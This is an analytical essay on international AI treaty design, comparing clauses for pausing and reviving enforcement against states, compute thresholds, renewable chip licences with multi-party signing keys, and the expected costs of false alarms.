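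In both drafts, the technical body can pause a run that shows "worrisome" capabilities until it considers the run safe. A party that discovers a run above the limits must halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Reviving the operating permission therefore takes a new decision, which is defensible because a mistaken restart could do much more harm than a mistaken pause, which leaves chips idle. But the drafts do not set a test for the decision, a date for reviewing the pause or a specific right of appeal, so a developer that had fixed the problem might wait indefinitely. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could also veto a restart that the technical body had approved.

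The book's draft handles chip factories better than training runs. If the agency cannot monitor a factory, production stops and may resume once the agency declares that acceptable monitoring is in place. That clause specifies the condition, the body that decides whether it has been met, and the consequence. The draft could have included a similar clause for training runs.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty centred on the power to pause AI development. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it at intervals during development. If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states should ensure that its development is paused. The abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the recommendations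 leave enforcement to governments. The treaty would not authorise the use of force, so a mistaken finding would do much less harm than under Article XII.

Scholefield and colleagues do not include a rule for resuming development after a pause. This omission matters because the tests are uncertain. They quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and they report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can perform a dangerous task in a test is not necessarily dangerous in practice. For example, a model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. If a pause lasts until the developer proves the model safe, it may never end, but if it lasts only while the institutes can show an unacceptable risk, development could resume whenever the evidence is unclear. The treaty needs to specify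 one of these burdens of proof before the first pause, while nobody knows whose model will be affected.

It also needs a rule for disagreements between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues expect that some tests will need such deep access and high security clearance that only the home country's institute can carry them out, and other members would have to accept its results. An American institute might therefore be the only body able to find that an American model should stop or may start again.

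Some earlier proposals did mention an end to the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that developers whose models failed tests for dangerous capabilities should stop certain work, that other developers should pause related work, and that all should resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Their scheme was mainly for companies and included no treaty body to decide whether the thresholds had been met. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a framework convention proposed in 2024 by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would prohibit development that carries unacceptable risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", but members could argue for years over what counts as adequate.

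### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states instead of individual companies or models. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise the plan, a certified state would have to meet international standards, restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, and require companies to hold a licence for training above a certain amount of compute. Trager and his co-authors suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

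One decision about certification would affect both kinds of permission. A state that lost its certificate would lose access to other members' markets, and those members would have to apply the restrictions to keep their own certificates, without needing to vote on sanctions. Regaining the certificate would reopen trade in the same way. This resembles the Kyoto Protocol's suspension of Greece, which recovered its rights by repairing its national system.

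The plan suits failures of regulation better than secret military projects. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage may accept the loss of some trade. Certification would also be hard to use against a large economy, since other members would hurt their own companies by cutting off the United States or China, and the organisation would face strong pressure never to withdraw either country's certificate. The word "civilian" in the title also leaves little doubt that the scheme excludes military AI. However, the threat of losing a certificate could persuade states that mainly want to buy chips and sell AI services, and a mistaken withdrawal would be fairly easy to reverse.

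### Changing the limits

An agreement can also suspend or relax its limits for everybody. In both of the longer drafts, the Director-General may change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Under the MIRI draft, both the United States and China must agree to keep the change. Under the book's draft, the Council has 24 hours to seek consensus and then decides by a majority of members present and voting.

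The Director-General might lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP after someone discovers a more efficient training method. If the Council does not approve the change, the old limit presumably returns automatically on day 31. The date is easy to establish, and a single official cannot impose a permanent restriction. But neither draft prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again the next day. It is also unclear whether a run halted under the temporary limit may continue when the limit lapses, or needs the approval that other halted runs require.

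Returning to the old limit can also make the agreement looser in practice. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued despite their proposed research ban, developers after three years could do with 10^24 FLOP what had required 2.7 × 10^25. A single Council member that benefited from this could block any lasting reduction of the threshold.

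The drafts give less detail on when it would be safe to train larger models again. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including a research field that has been solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) successfully for years and strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open, and the limits remain until the United States and China agree to raise them.

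Finke calls a condition for raising the compute limit a "relaxation condition" and compares seven types by how accurately they track the risk, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a good precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify but bears little relation to the risk. Progress in safety research and society's preparations tracks the risk more accurately, but governments may disagree about whether there has been enough. Finke points out that if the condition is a long period without serious AI incidents, somebody who wants to keep the limits could deliberately cause one. A developer that wants the limits lifted would have a similar incentive to satisfy the wording of a condition without reducing the danger.

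Finke therefore recommends that a new organisation spend the agreement's first five years working out suitable conditions. The organisation's proposals would not take effect automatically, because he thinks that, acting alone, it might set conditions that some members considered too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

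Finke's plan puts the burden of agreement on governments that want to keep the limits, because a member that wants unrestricted training can refuse both the proposed conditions and an extension, and wait for the term to run out. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Finke's plan is easier to join because governments know the limits can expire. The MIRI rule is safer if the danger remains after five years, because restoring a limit after it lapses would not undo the training of a dangerous model. But the MIRI rule also gives a state that thinks the limits are no longer needed more reason to withdraw, which the draft counters with the duty to dismantle and the threat of Protective Actions.

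Finke's relaxation conditions govern only increases in the limit. Suppose members raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP because a new safety method appears to work, and a year later researchers show that the method fails. Members would need a new agreement to lower it. They could avoid this by making each increase conditional, so that the earlier limit returned automatically if the organisation reported that the method no longer met the standard. A mistaken report would interrupt some training runs, but the organisation could withdraw it. Models already trained under the higher limit would need separate rules on storage and use.

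## AI chips that stop unless their licence is renewed

Under the draft agreements, a state that loses permission to train a model still has to switch off its own machines, or other governments have to make it. Some researchers want to build the permission into the chips as a licence that expires. The chips would stop when the licence ran out and start again only after enough governments had signed a new one.

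### How a licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version in five steps:

1. A regulator writes a small file that identifies one chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor, the chip may run.
2. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip can check this signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
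3. When the chip starts up, it checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence is new and meant for this chip.
4. If so, the chip adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it does no computing.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so this licence would last

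10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^5 seconds,

or about six days. In that time ten thousand chips, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, could perform 2.2 × 10^24 operations, over twice the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. A licence that only switches chips on and off is therefore a poor defence against a short run, though it could stop a project that needs many months.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more selective design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what the chip does. The second processor could allow ordinary work but block a training run above a set size unless the authorities had signed a licence for that particular run.

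*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that shorter licences give governments quicker control but create more work for operators. Operators can deliver the licence file by any channel, so even a data centre with no internet connection could use the system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes the option of letting a chip run at reduced capacity, instead of stopping, when its licence expires.

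When a licence expires, permission to operate the chip is only suspended, because the chip remains intact and a new licence restarts it. The licence expires at a set date or meter reading, so nobody has to find a breach first. This avoids the kind of argument that divided the Security Council over Iraq, but it also lets a government stop another country's chips without giving a reason, by not renewing their licences.

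### Three keys

An agreement could require signatures from several states. Petrie suggested two-thirds of the approved regulators as one possibility. Petrie and Aarne set out the necessary check as a program of a few lines, though theirs was for software updates. The program ignores signers who are not on an approved list, counts each of the others once, and accepts the file if the count reaches the required number.

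Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold one signing key, and every AI chip in their territories needs a new licence every three months. The United States suspects that China is training a forbidden model and stops signing licences for Chinese chips.

If renewal requires all three signatures and the United States refuses to sign, China's chips stop as their current licences expire, even if the EU thinks the American accusation is false. China can respond by refusing to sign for American chips. Within three months both countries' data centres could be idle, and the EU could not restart either.

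If two of the three parties' signatures are enough to renew a licence, China can sign for its own chips and needs one more signature. If the United States refuses, the chips keep running only if the EU believes China and signs. If they stop, China cannot retaliate by withholding its own signature, because the United States and the EU can license each other's chips.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop China's chips | Who can keep them running | If one key-holder does not sign |
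|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nobody, unless China also refuses to sign | China alone | They run |
| Two | The United States and the EU together | China and one other | They run if the other two sign |
| Three | Any one key-holder | All three together | They stop |

If a licence needs k signatures from n key-holders, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that under a two-of-three rule, two key-holders could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

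A government's power to apply pressure by refusing to sign depends heavily on whether each licence covers an individual chip or all chips at once. With individual licences, the United States can stop China's chips and keep its own running. A government that refuses to sign a common licence also puts its own chips at risk, so refusal is a riskier way to apply pressure.

Aarne and Petrie's basic design uses common rules that expire after a fixed period, such as three months. All the key-holders must sign any change to the rules, but a majority can extend the existing ones, so a dispute over new rules leaves the old ones in force instead of shutting down the chips. With three states holding keys, two could still let the rules expire, though they would lose the use of their own chips too. Requiring only one signature for an extension would prevent this, but it would also let a single state prolong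 rules that the other two had come to consider dangerous.

### Renewal or a shutdown switch

With a shutdown switch, chips run until somebody orders them to stop. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, lists such a switch as a possible method of monitoring chips. The Executive Council could use it to disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States and China could each presumably prevent the shutdown of their own chips. If both governments instead had to sign every licence, each could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign.

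If a licence needs two signatures out of three, any two key-holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign. An off switch that any two can operate gives them the same power. The two systems differ when a key-holder does nothing, perhaps because its government has fallen or its officials cannot agree. Inaction counts towards stopping the chips under a licence, but towards letting them run under a switch.

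Petrie and colleagues consider non-renewal the only reliable way to turn chips off remotely, because the owner controls what information reaches a chip and an order to stop might never arrive. Non-renewal works without sending the chip anything, but it takes effect only when the current licence runs out, whereas a working off switch could stop the chip the same day. Stopping by default is probably more dangerous than running by default for a chip that runs a hospital's systems, but the reverse seems true for a cluster built to train the largest models.

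Neither device determines when a suspended state should be allowed to use its chips again. The agreement could oblige governments to sign the licence once inspectors were satisfied, much as the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had to restore Greece's trading rights after a favourable review. But a chip checks only for signatures, not why one is missing, so a government that refused to sign in breach of this duty would still keep the chips idle.

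One solution would be to give the third key to the inspectorate and require signatures from any two of the three keyholders. The inspectorate would then decide whenever the United States and China disagreed about whether Chinese chips should keep running. The two governments could still overrule it by agreeing.

### Abuse of the keys

The most obvious objection is that a key-holder could use its power for purposes unrelated to AI safety, such as winning a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie answer that an agreement could allow the system to be used only against real threats to international security, and apply it only to specialised AI chips, not personal devices. They also suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused.

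That last safeguard works well for a country without a key, which would need only one friendly key-holder to renew its licences. It would not restrain the key-holders, because each could license its own chips indefinitely. The United States and China therefore could not abuse the rule against each other, but it also would not stop either from breaking the agreement. Under any of these rules, states without keys would depend on the key-holders. Aarne and Petrie propose that a group of smaller states could hold a key collectively.

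Governments may also distrust the lock itself, especially if a rival designed it. The 2025 reports recommend a fully open design that every party can inspect. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if this is not enough, each device could contain two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differ. In their illustration, this might raise the cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

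Locks could even make an agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals, in which each values a lasting agreement at 1, victory in an unrestricted AI race at U, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the probability that the first state to break the agreement would otherwise win, both states do better to comply when

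U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning exceeds about 74%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe. If a state valued defeat at 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 61%.

The type of agreement affects q. If members rely on inspections alone and catch one member cheating, the others can drop their own limits at once. If their chips are locked and one state has escaped the lock, the others may need time to unlock theirs while the cheater builds a lead. The cheater could also refuse to sign any change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided the checks work. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of unrestricted computing could do catastrophic damage, which they considered implausible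 in 2025.

### Civilian services

If hospitals, banks and power companies run their systems on licensed chips, a diplomatic dispute could interrupt services unrelated to frontier training. Petrie and colleagues propose a minimum level of function that no government can withdraw, so that a chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie add that an agreement might subject only research chips to the veto and let the chips that serve customers fall back on this minimum.

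A minimum that nobody can revoke seems a good way to protect users who depend on essential services, but it also means nobody can force them to accept a correction if the minimum turns out to contain a mistake. An approved model may also prove dangerous years later. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is hard to choose, since a generous minimum leaves governments little control and a very low one is hardly better than a shutdown. They warn that the feature would be difficult to build into early versions.

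### How ready is the technology?

Early forecasts were optimistic. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version, using software built into existing chips, could have a proof of concept in three months and reach customers within a year. NVIDIA's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the main security features. A more secure hardware version would take two to four years. These estimates were for a willing manufacturer, and Petrie acknowledged that the firmware version would offer limited protection against physical tampering.

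In the same year, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published estimates for a range of on-chip controls. As Scher and colleagues report them, a design able to withstand a capable state that feared being caught would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions might be ready in months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then and thought the more secure design would still take two to five years. Installation would take additional time, though they hoped existing chips could be retrofitted in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

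The target in the 2025 reports was large-scale deployment by 2027. Petrie and Aarne thought deployment possible in two to four years if the equipment proved easy to add to existing machines. They estimated a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years if manufacturers had to build it into new chips: one to four years for the design and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. On that estimate, if design began in January 2027, the new chips would displace older ones between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034.

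Manufacturers would probably include renewable licensing only if regulation or a treaty required it, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes such licensing as a "controllable pause button". The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location, a much smaller demand than a renewable licence. That August, NVIDIA publicly opposed remote shutdown switches, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. China's internet regulator had just questioned the company about alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA denied that there were any. The dispute suggests that it would be hard to persuade either the US or China to accept a licensing mechanism designed by the other's companies.

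Finke (2026) describes shared control of AI hardware as the more favourable case for an agreement, but assumes in his analysis that governments will not have that control.

### Chips without the lock

Even a perfect lock would not affect the chips that companies have already bought. Aarne and Petrie would register these older chips, keep large numbers of them in supervised data centres and wait for newer models to make them obsolete. They would tolerate small quantities outside the system because the most powerful models need far more. Scher and colleagues are less willing to wait, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A licensing system would therefore still need inspectors for many years after it began.

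A state with its own chip industry could also leave the system by making new chips without the lock. That would take time, giving the other states a chance to respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading production across several countries so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. They note that no state or bloc has a complete domestic supply chain even now. This would make leaving harder, but any country with an indispensable factory could then threaten to cut off the supply of chips, whether or not it held a key.

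## One suspected breach under six kinds of clause

In the data-centre case, eleven states suspended their permission to act against the twelfth after it closed a forbidden project. A year later, the site's electricity use is climbing. Suppose the neighbour's intelligence service now believes that the building contains 10,000 undeclared chips, each equal to an H100. The wording of the suspension determines what the other members may do and how soon.

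Comparing the possible wordings requires a few more invented details. The agreement's training limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft. A decision requires seven of the twelve members' votes, and three members have a veto. Eight members believe the neighbour, including one with a veto. Another member with a veto is an ally of the suspected state and will protect it. The suspended authorisation covers an embargo on chips, a freeze on assets and, as a last resort, the destruction of the data centre.

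### How much the chips can do in five or thirty days

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the 10,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.9 days and 10^25 in about 29. Two of the Security Council's clauses set periods of five and thirty days. A run that starts on the day of the complaint would therefore pass 10^24 FLOP two days before the shorter period ends, and 10^25 a day before the longer one does. In five days the chips perform 1.7 × 10^24 operations, over half of what Scher and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025.

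The clocks work better against smaller clusters. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 5,800 chips in five days, or about 970 in thirty. The clocks also work better if the real danger begins with larger runs. Even at the end of a thirty-day clock, the 10,000 chips would have completed only about a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

### Who may act, and on what day

The table assumes that the chips start work on day 0, when somebody first raises the alarm, and that an official's report or a member's notice follows the same day. "Lawful" means lawful under the agreement. The UN Charter's limits on the use of force apply in every row.

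| Wording | Who can start the return | Who can block it | First day of lawful action | Computation by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (resolution 687) | Disputed: any member, or only the members voting together | Disputed: nobody, or the ally | Day 0 or never | None, or no limit |
| New decision (resolution 861) | Any member that calls a vote after an official's report | The ally, by its veto | The day of the vote; never in this case | No limit |
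| Official's report (resolution 1022) | The head of the inspectorate | Seven members, if nobody vetoes | Day 5 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Member's notice (resolution 2231) | Any member | Seven members, if nobody vetoes | Day 30 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Standing permission (MIRI's Article XII) | Any member with credible evidence | Nobody beforehand | Day 0 in an emergency | None |
| Chip licence that lapses | Enough key-holders who refuse to sign | Enough key-holders who sign | Expiry, up to day 90 for a three-month licence | Up to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

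If the members wrote nothing about revival, the neighbour can argue, as the United States did in 2003, that a breach revives the earlier authorisation, and act the same morning. The ally can argue, as France did, that action requires a new vote, which the ally will then veto. The suspected state cannot know which reading will apply until a member acts on one, and in practice the militarily strongest members would decide.

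Under a clause that requires a new decision, the members could meet within hours of a report, and eight of them would vote for action. But the ally would veto it, however good the evidence. Under the same clause, a state without an ally that held a veto could have faced an embargo by that evening.

Under the Yugoslav wording, the ally cannot stop the embargo alone. It would need seven votes to keep the authorisation suspended, and even then the decision could be vetoed by the member that believes the neighbour. The neighbour cannot start the process, however; only the head of the inspectorate can. The UN Security Council counted its five days from receipt of the report, so the time spent investigating is added to them. If inspectors need a day to get in and another to write their report, the measures return on day 7, by which time the chips have performed 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

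The inspectors would have an easy job because they would not have to work out what the chips are computing. Members must declare any cluster of more than 16 chips, so 10,000 undeclared chips already break the rules. Scher and colleagues point out that anybody who walks into a large data centre will recognise it at once. The weather-forecast story explains the electricity use but not why the chips were missing from the register.

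The Iranian wording lets the neighbour start the return of sanctions itself, without persuading an official. But the suspected state also knows exactly how long it has before they return. A government that only wanted to finish one run could keep negotiating for 29 days while it did so. If the project needs a year, the month is useful for negotiating because the state still has something to give up.

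Article XII of the MIRI draft is the only one of the six clauses that clearly lets the neighbour stop the run before it reaches the limit. But Article II's presumption about a state's aims applies to breaches of the training limits, not to hidden chips, so the neighbour would have to show that a forbidden project was under way or imminent without being able to see inside the building. A frightened government would probably treat the chips as sufficient proof, and nobody would review its decision until after the building had been destroyed.

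Licences stop the run only if the undeclared chips contain the lock. If the state diverted licensed chips from a monitored site, they would stop when their licences expired. With three-month licences, the average wait would be 45 days, long enough for 10,000 chips to perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep the total below 10^24 FLOP, the licences would have to last less than three days. The other members could also refuse to license the state's declared chips, but this would disrupt its hospitals and banks and leave the hidden project running.

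### How often would the alarm be false?

A fast clause is attractive only if most of the states that intelligence flags are really in breach. Suppose that 5% of suspected states are in breach, and that intelligence flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, because nobody has a record of suspected breaches of AI agreements from which to estimate them.

Out of 2,000 suspected states, 100 would be guilty, and the intelligence would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 1,900 innocent ones. So 80 of the 175 flagged states, or about 46%, would be guilty. Because most suspects are innocent, even a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

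| Suspects who are guilty | Guilty states flagged | Innocent states flagged | Chance that a flagged state is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |

Reducing false alarms makes each alarm much more reliable, while detecting more real breaches hardly does, which is a reason to spend money on checking alarms as well as on raising them. The state has broken the agreement once, so perhaps 20% is a fairer starting estimate of the chance of a breach than 5%, and the same intelligence would then be right four times out of five. But a past offender also attracts more suspicion, including from neighbours that had other quarrels with it.

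If an inspection is as accurate as the intelligence and its errors are independent, a positive result raises the probability of guilt from 46% to 93%, and a negative one lowers it to 15%. But inspectors who go only where the neighbour sends them, and interpret what they find in light of its report, may repeat its mistake.

Letting every member raise an effective alarm has the opposite result. Suppose each of the other eleven states collects its own intelligence, with the same error rates, and any one of them may revive the authorisation. The chance that at least one of them wrongly flags an innocent state is

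1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 43%.

At least one of the eleven members would almost certainly flag a guilty state, but if 5% of suspects were guilty, only about 11% of the states that faced revival would be. Governments share intelligence and copy each other's errors, so the true figure would probably lie between 11% and 46%. The calculation still counts against Article XII, which lets the most alarmed member act without convincing the other ten.

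### When is revival worth the risk?

Whether 46% is enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability of a breach, F the cost of wrongly reviving the authorisation against an innocent state, and M the cost of missing a real breach. Revival does harm only if the state is innocent, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving the authorisation suspended costs p × M on average. Revival is worthwhile when

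p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F ÷ (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a state flagged on the first set of figures falls just below it.

F and M differ from one measure to another, and M should include only the harm that the measure would have prevented. Suppose the harm from a successful forbidden project is 100, again an invented number. A chip embargo might have a 5% chance of stopping the project, so M is 5, and it might do an innocent state 1 unit of harm, so F is 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, and the members should impose the embargo on the basis of the intelligence alone. Destroying the data centre might have a 60% chance of stopping the project, so M is 60. If the deaths and the risk of retaliation bring the harm of a mistaken attack to 120, the threshold is 67%. At 46% the members should not attack. At 93%, after an inspection,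 attacking would have the lower expected harm, unless the risk of a war between nuclear powers raised F above about 800.

A single authorisation that covers both the embargo and an attack therefore has no sensible threshold. A threshold low enough for the embargo makes attacks far too easy to authorise, and one high enough for an attack means the members can hardly ever use the embargo.

People who expect superintelligence to kill everybody will object that M is vastly larger than any of these figures. Scher and colleagues compare creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. But a large enough M makes the rule absurd. On the original figures, 20 of the 1,825 cleared states are guilty, so a cleared state still has a 1.1% chance of being guilty. If M is more than about ninety times F, the rule recommends attacking cleared states too.

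There are two good replies to this objection. First, M has to reflect the chance that this particular run would produce a superintelligence, which is presumably small at 10^24 FLOP, a level dozens of existing models have already exceeded. Second, F may be enormous, since an attack on a nuclear-armed state could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Governments could not agree on a number from either reply during a crisis, so they need to agree on the evidence for each measure beforehand.

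A state that acts alone is also likely to give F too little weight, because most of F falls on the state it attacks. If the two errors are equally harmful but the neighbour counts only a tenth of the other side's losses, its threshold drops from 50% to 9%.

The rule as stated compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out the option of waiting a day for inspectors. If F and M are both 1, the expected loss is 0.54 from acting on the intelligence and 0.46 from doing nothing. Waiting for the inspection and following its result has an expected loss of 0.12, plus any loss from the delay. During that day the chips perform about a third of the operations that the agreement allows for a complete run. On these figures, waiting is better unless the delay destroys over nine-tenths of the benefit of acting.

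### Letting the measures end

A mistaken embargo does more harm the longer it lasts, and a veto in the UN Security Council can keep it in place for a very long time. David Caron, an American international lawyer, described the problem in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), when the embargo on Iraq was three years old. A permanent member can veto the ending of a measure that most members no longer want, which Caron called the "reverse veto". He proposed that the resolution creating a measure also set a different voting rule for ending it.

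The clauses on Yugoslavia and Iran changed the voting rule for reimposing sanctions but not for lifting them again. Under the same wording, an innocent state in the data-centre case could stay under embargo for as long as one accuser with a veto refused to admit a mistake.

Suppose a wrongful embargo does 1 unit of harm for each month it lasts and a missed breach does 10. If the embargo ends within three months, F is 3 and the threshold for reviving it is 23%. If it lasts three years, F is 36 and the threshold is 78%. An alarm that is right 46% of the time justifies the short embargo but not the long one. Members that make a measure easy to end can therefore justify starting it on weaker evidence.

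A guilty state could wait for a short embargo to expire, especially if its ally can veto an extension. Caron's remedy can address this if an ordinary majority can extend the embargo and no member has a veto over the extension. The members that hold vetoes would probably resist because each would lose the power to protect its allies, although each would also gain protection from a rival that wanted to punish those allies indefinitely.

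### Would states join, and would they comply?

States will judge a revival clause before they sign, and the most careful work on how such clauses affect that decision is about trade. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study escape clauses, which let a country suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. In their mathematical model, two governments first bargain over a penalty for using the clause. They then set their trade barriers repeatedly, while unpredictable political pressure at home sometimes makes it very hard to keep the barriers low. A government under such pressure may raise a barrier for one period and accept the penalty. The other government does not retaliate, partly because it may later want to use the clause itself.

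Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty. A penalty that is too low lets governments use the clause constantly, so the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. With a moderate penalty, cooperation lasts longer than it would without the clause. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that the clause makes agreement easier to reach, because the initial division of gains is less final. Both results support conjectures in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, that states build more flexibility into an agreement when the future is uncertain and when they disagree about who gains.

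An AI agreement could reasonably sell temporary relief from some of the duties in the MIRI draft, such as giving fourteen days' notice before moving chips or updating the chip register every ninety days. It should not sell relief from the training limit, even though the future of AI is very uncertain and this reasoning therefore favours a flexible agreement. The reasoning comes from trade, where a barrier stops doing damage once it is removed, but a forbidden model still exists after the developer has paid for it. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles had no escape clauses of this kind.

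The argument about how burdensome an escape clause should be also applies to making accusations. Rosendorff and Milner observe that governments have less burdensome ways to protect an industry than the formal escape clause, such as complaints about unfairly priced imports, and they expect governments to use these more often. Under an AI agreement, a rival could complain every month if doing so were no burden, but a small state with good evidence might keep quiet if the burden were too great.

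The earlier error rates allow a rough comparison of how well the clauses encourage compliance. A penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes the penalty more likely. If one official makes the finding, a cheating state faces an 80% chance of revival and an innocent suspect a 5% chance, a difference of 75 percentage points. If any of eleven members can revive the authorisation, the chances are nearly 100% and 43%, a difference of 57 points. The second arrangement catches more cheats but deters cheating less, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If the finding needs both intelligence and an independent inspection, the chances are 64% and 0.25%, a difference of about 64 points. This deters a little less than a single official's finding, but a state that complies faces almost no risk of a mistaken revival.

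A clause that needs a new decision does not deter a state with a loyal ally among the veto-holders, which is why such a state would sign it. Governments could also readily sign an agreement with no revival rule, since each could interpret it in its own way. Article XII puts pressure on states to join because it exposes outsiders to attack as well as members, and Article I denies outsiders AI infrastructure that members may use under supervision. A weak state would probably join on those terms without any loyalty to the agreement. Finke warns that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

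Finke expects that without shared control of chips, states will comply mainly to protect their reputations. If he is right, the finding of a breach may matter more than the embargo. A public statement from inspectors whom most governments trust could hurt a state that wants to keep trading and signing agreements much more than an accusation from a hostile neighbour would.

### A model clause

The following clause is meant to combine the better features of the six. It covers the return of an enforcement authorisation that members have suspended against one state. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

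> 1. Any member may complain to the inspectorate that the state has resumed the conduct for which members suspended the authorisation. The complaining member gives the inspectorate its evidence in confidence. If the inspectorate finds no breach, that member pays for the inspection.

Any member can complain, because any member may be the one with the evidence. The fee discourages frivolous complaints, and members could scale it to national income so that poor states can afford it. Confidentiality lets an intelligence service share a satellite image or a supplier's name without making it public, though some services will refuse even then.

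> 2. The inspectorate finds a breach only if the evidence, including evidence from its own inspection, makes it highly probable that the state has exceeded a training limit or holds an undeclared cluster above the permitted size. If the state does not admit inspectors within 24 hours, the inspectorate may treat the refusal as a breach for the purposes of paragraph 5(a).

"Highly probable" means something like the 93% in the example, not the 46%. Inspectors can count both kinds of breach, so they do not have to judge what the government intended. A refusal to admit inspectors may have an innocent explanation, such as military secrets at the same site, so it can bring back only the chip embargo.

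> 3. The head of the inspectorate makes the finding in a signed document stating that it revives the measures in paragraph 5. If the post is vacant, the most senior deputy signs.

Nobody could then mistake a critical resolution or a worried speech for a finding, as Britain did with the Security Council's statements on Iraq. Without a deputy, a member might prevent findings by blocking the appointment of a new head. Great powers may dislike giving one official this much influence. They could replace the head with a panel of three if two signatures were enough.

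> 4. The inspectorate reports within three days of the complaint. Until it reports, the state keeps all AI chips at the site switched off, except those the inspectorate has listed as essential to public services. The measures return two days after an adverse report unless seven members vote to keep them suspended. No member has a veto in this vote.

The shutdown is the main protection against a fast project. If the state obeys within a day of the complaint, its 10,000 chips will perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations before stopping, a third of the limit. If it disobeys, the inspectors will see the machines running or be refused entry, and either will help to prove the breach. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, three idle days cost an innocent owner about $1.4 million, much less than a mistaken embargo would cost.

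A rival could still abuse the shutdown by complaining repeatedly. The MIRI draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, which at three days each would mean sixty idle days. A limit of four would be better here, and any more would require the members' approval.

Without a veto, neither the suspected state's ally nor its accuser can decide the vote alone. The lack of a veto is probably the hardest part of the clause to negotiate. If the great powers insist on one, the Yugoslav rule is the next best choice, because it at least prevents the ally from blocking the embargo.

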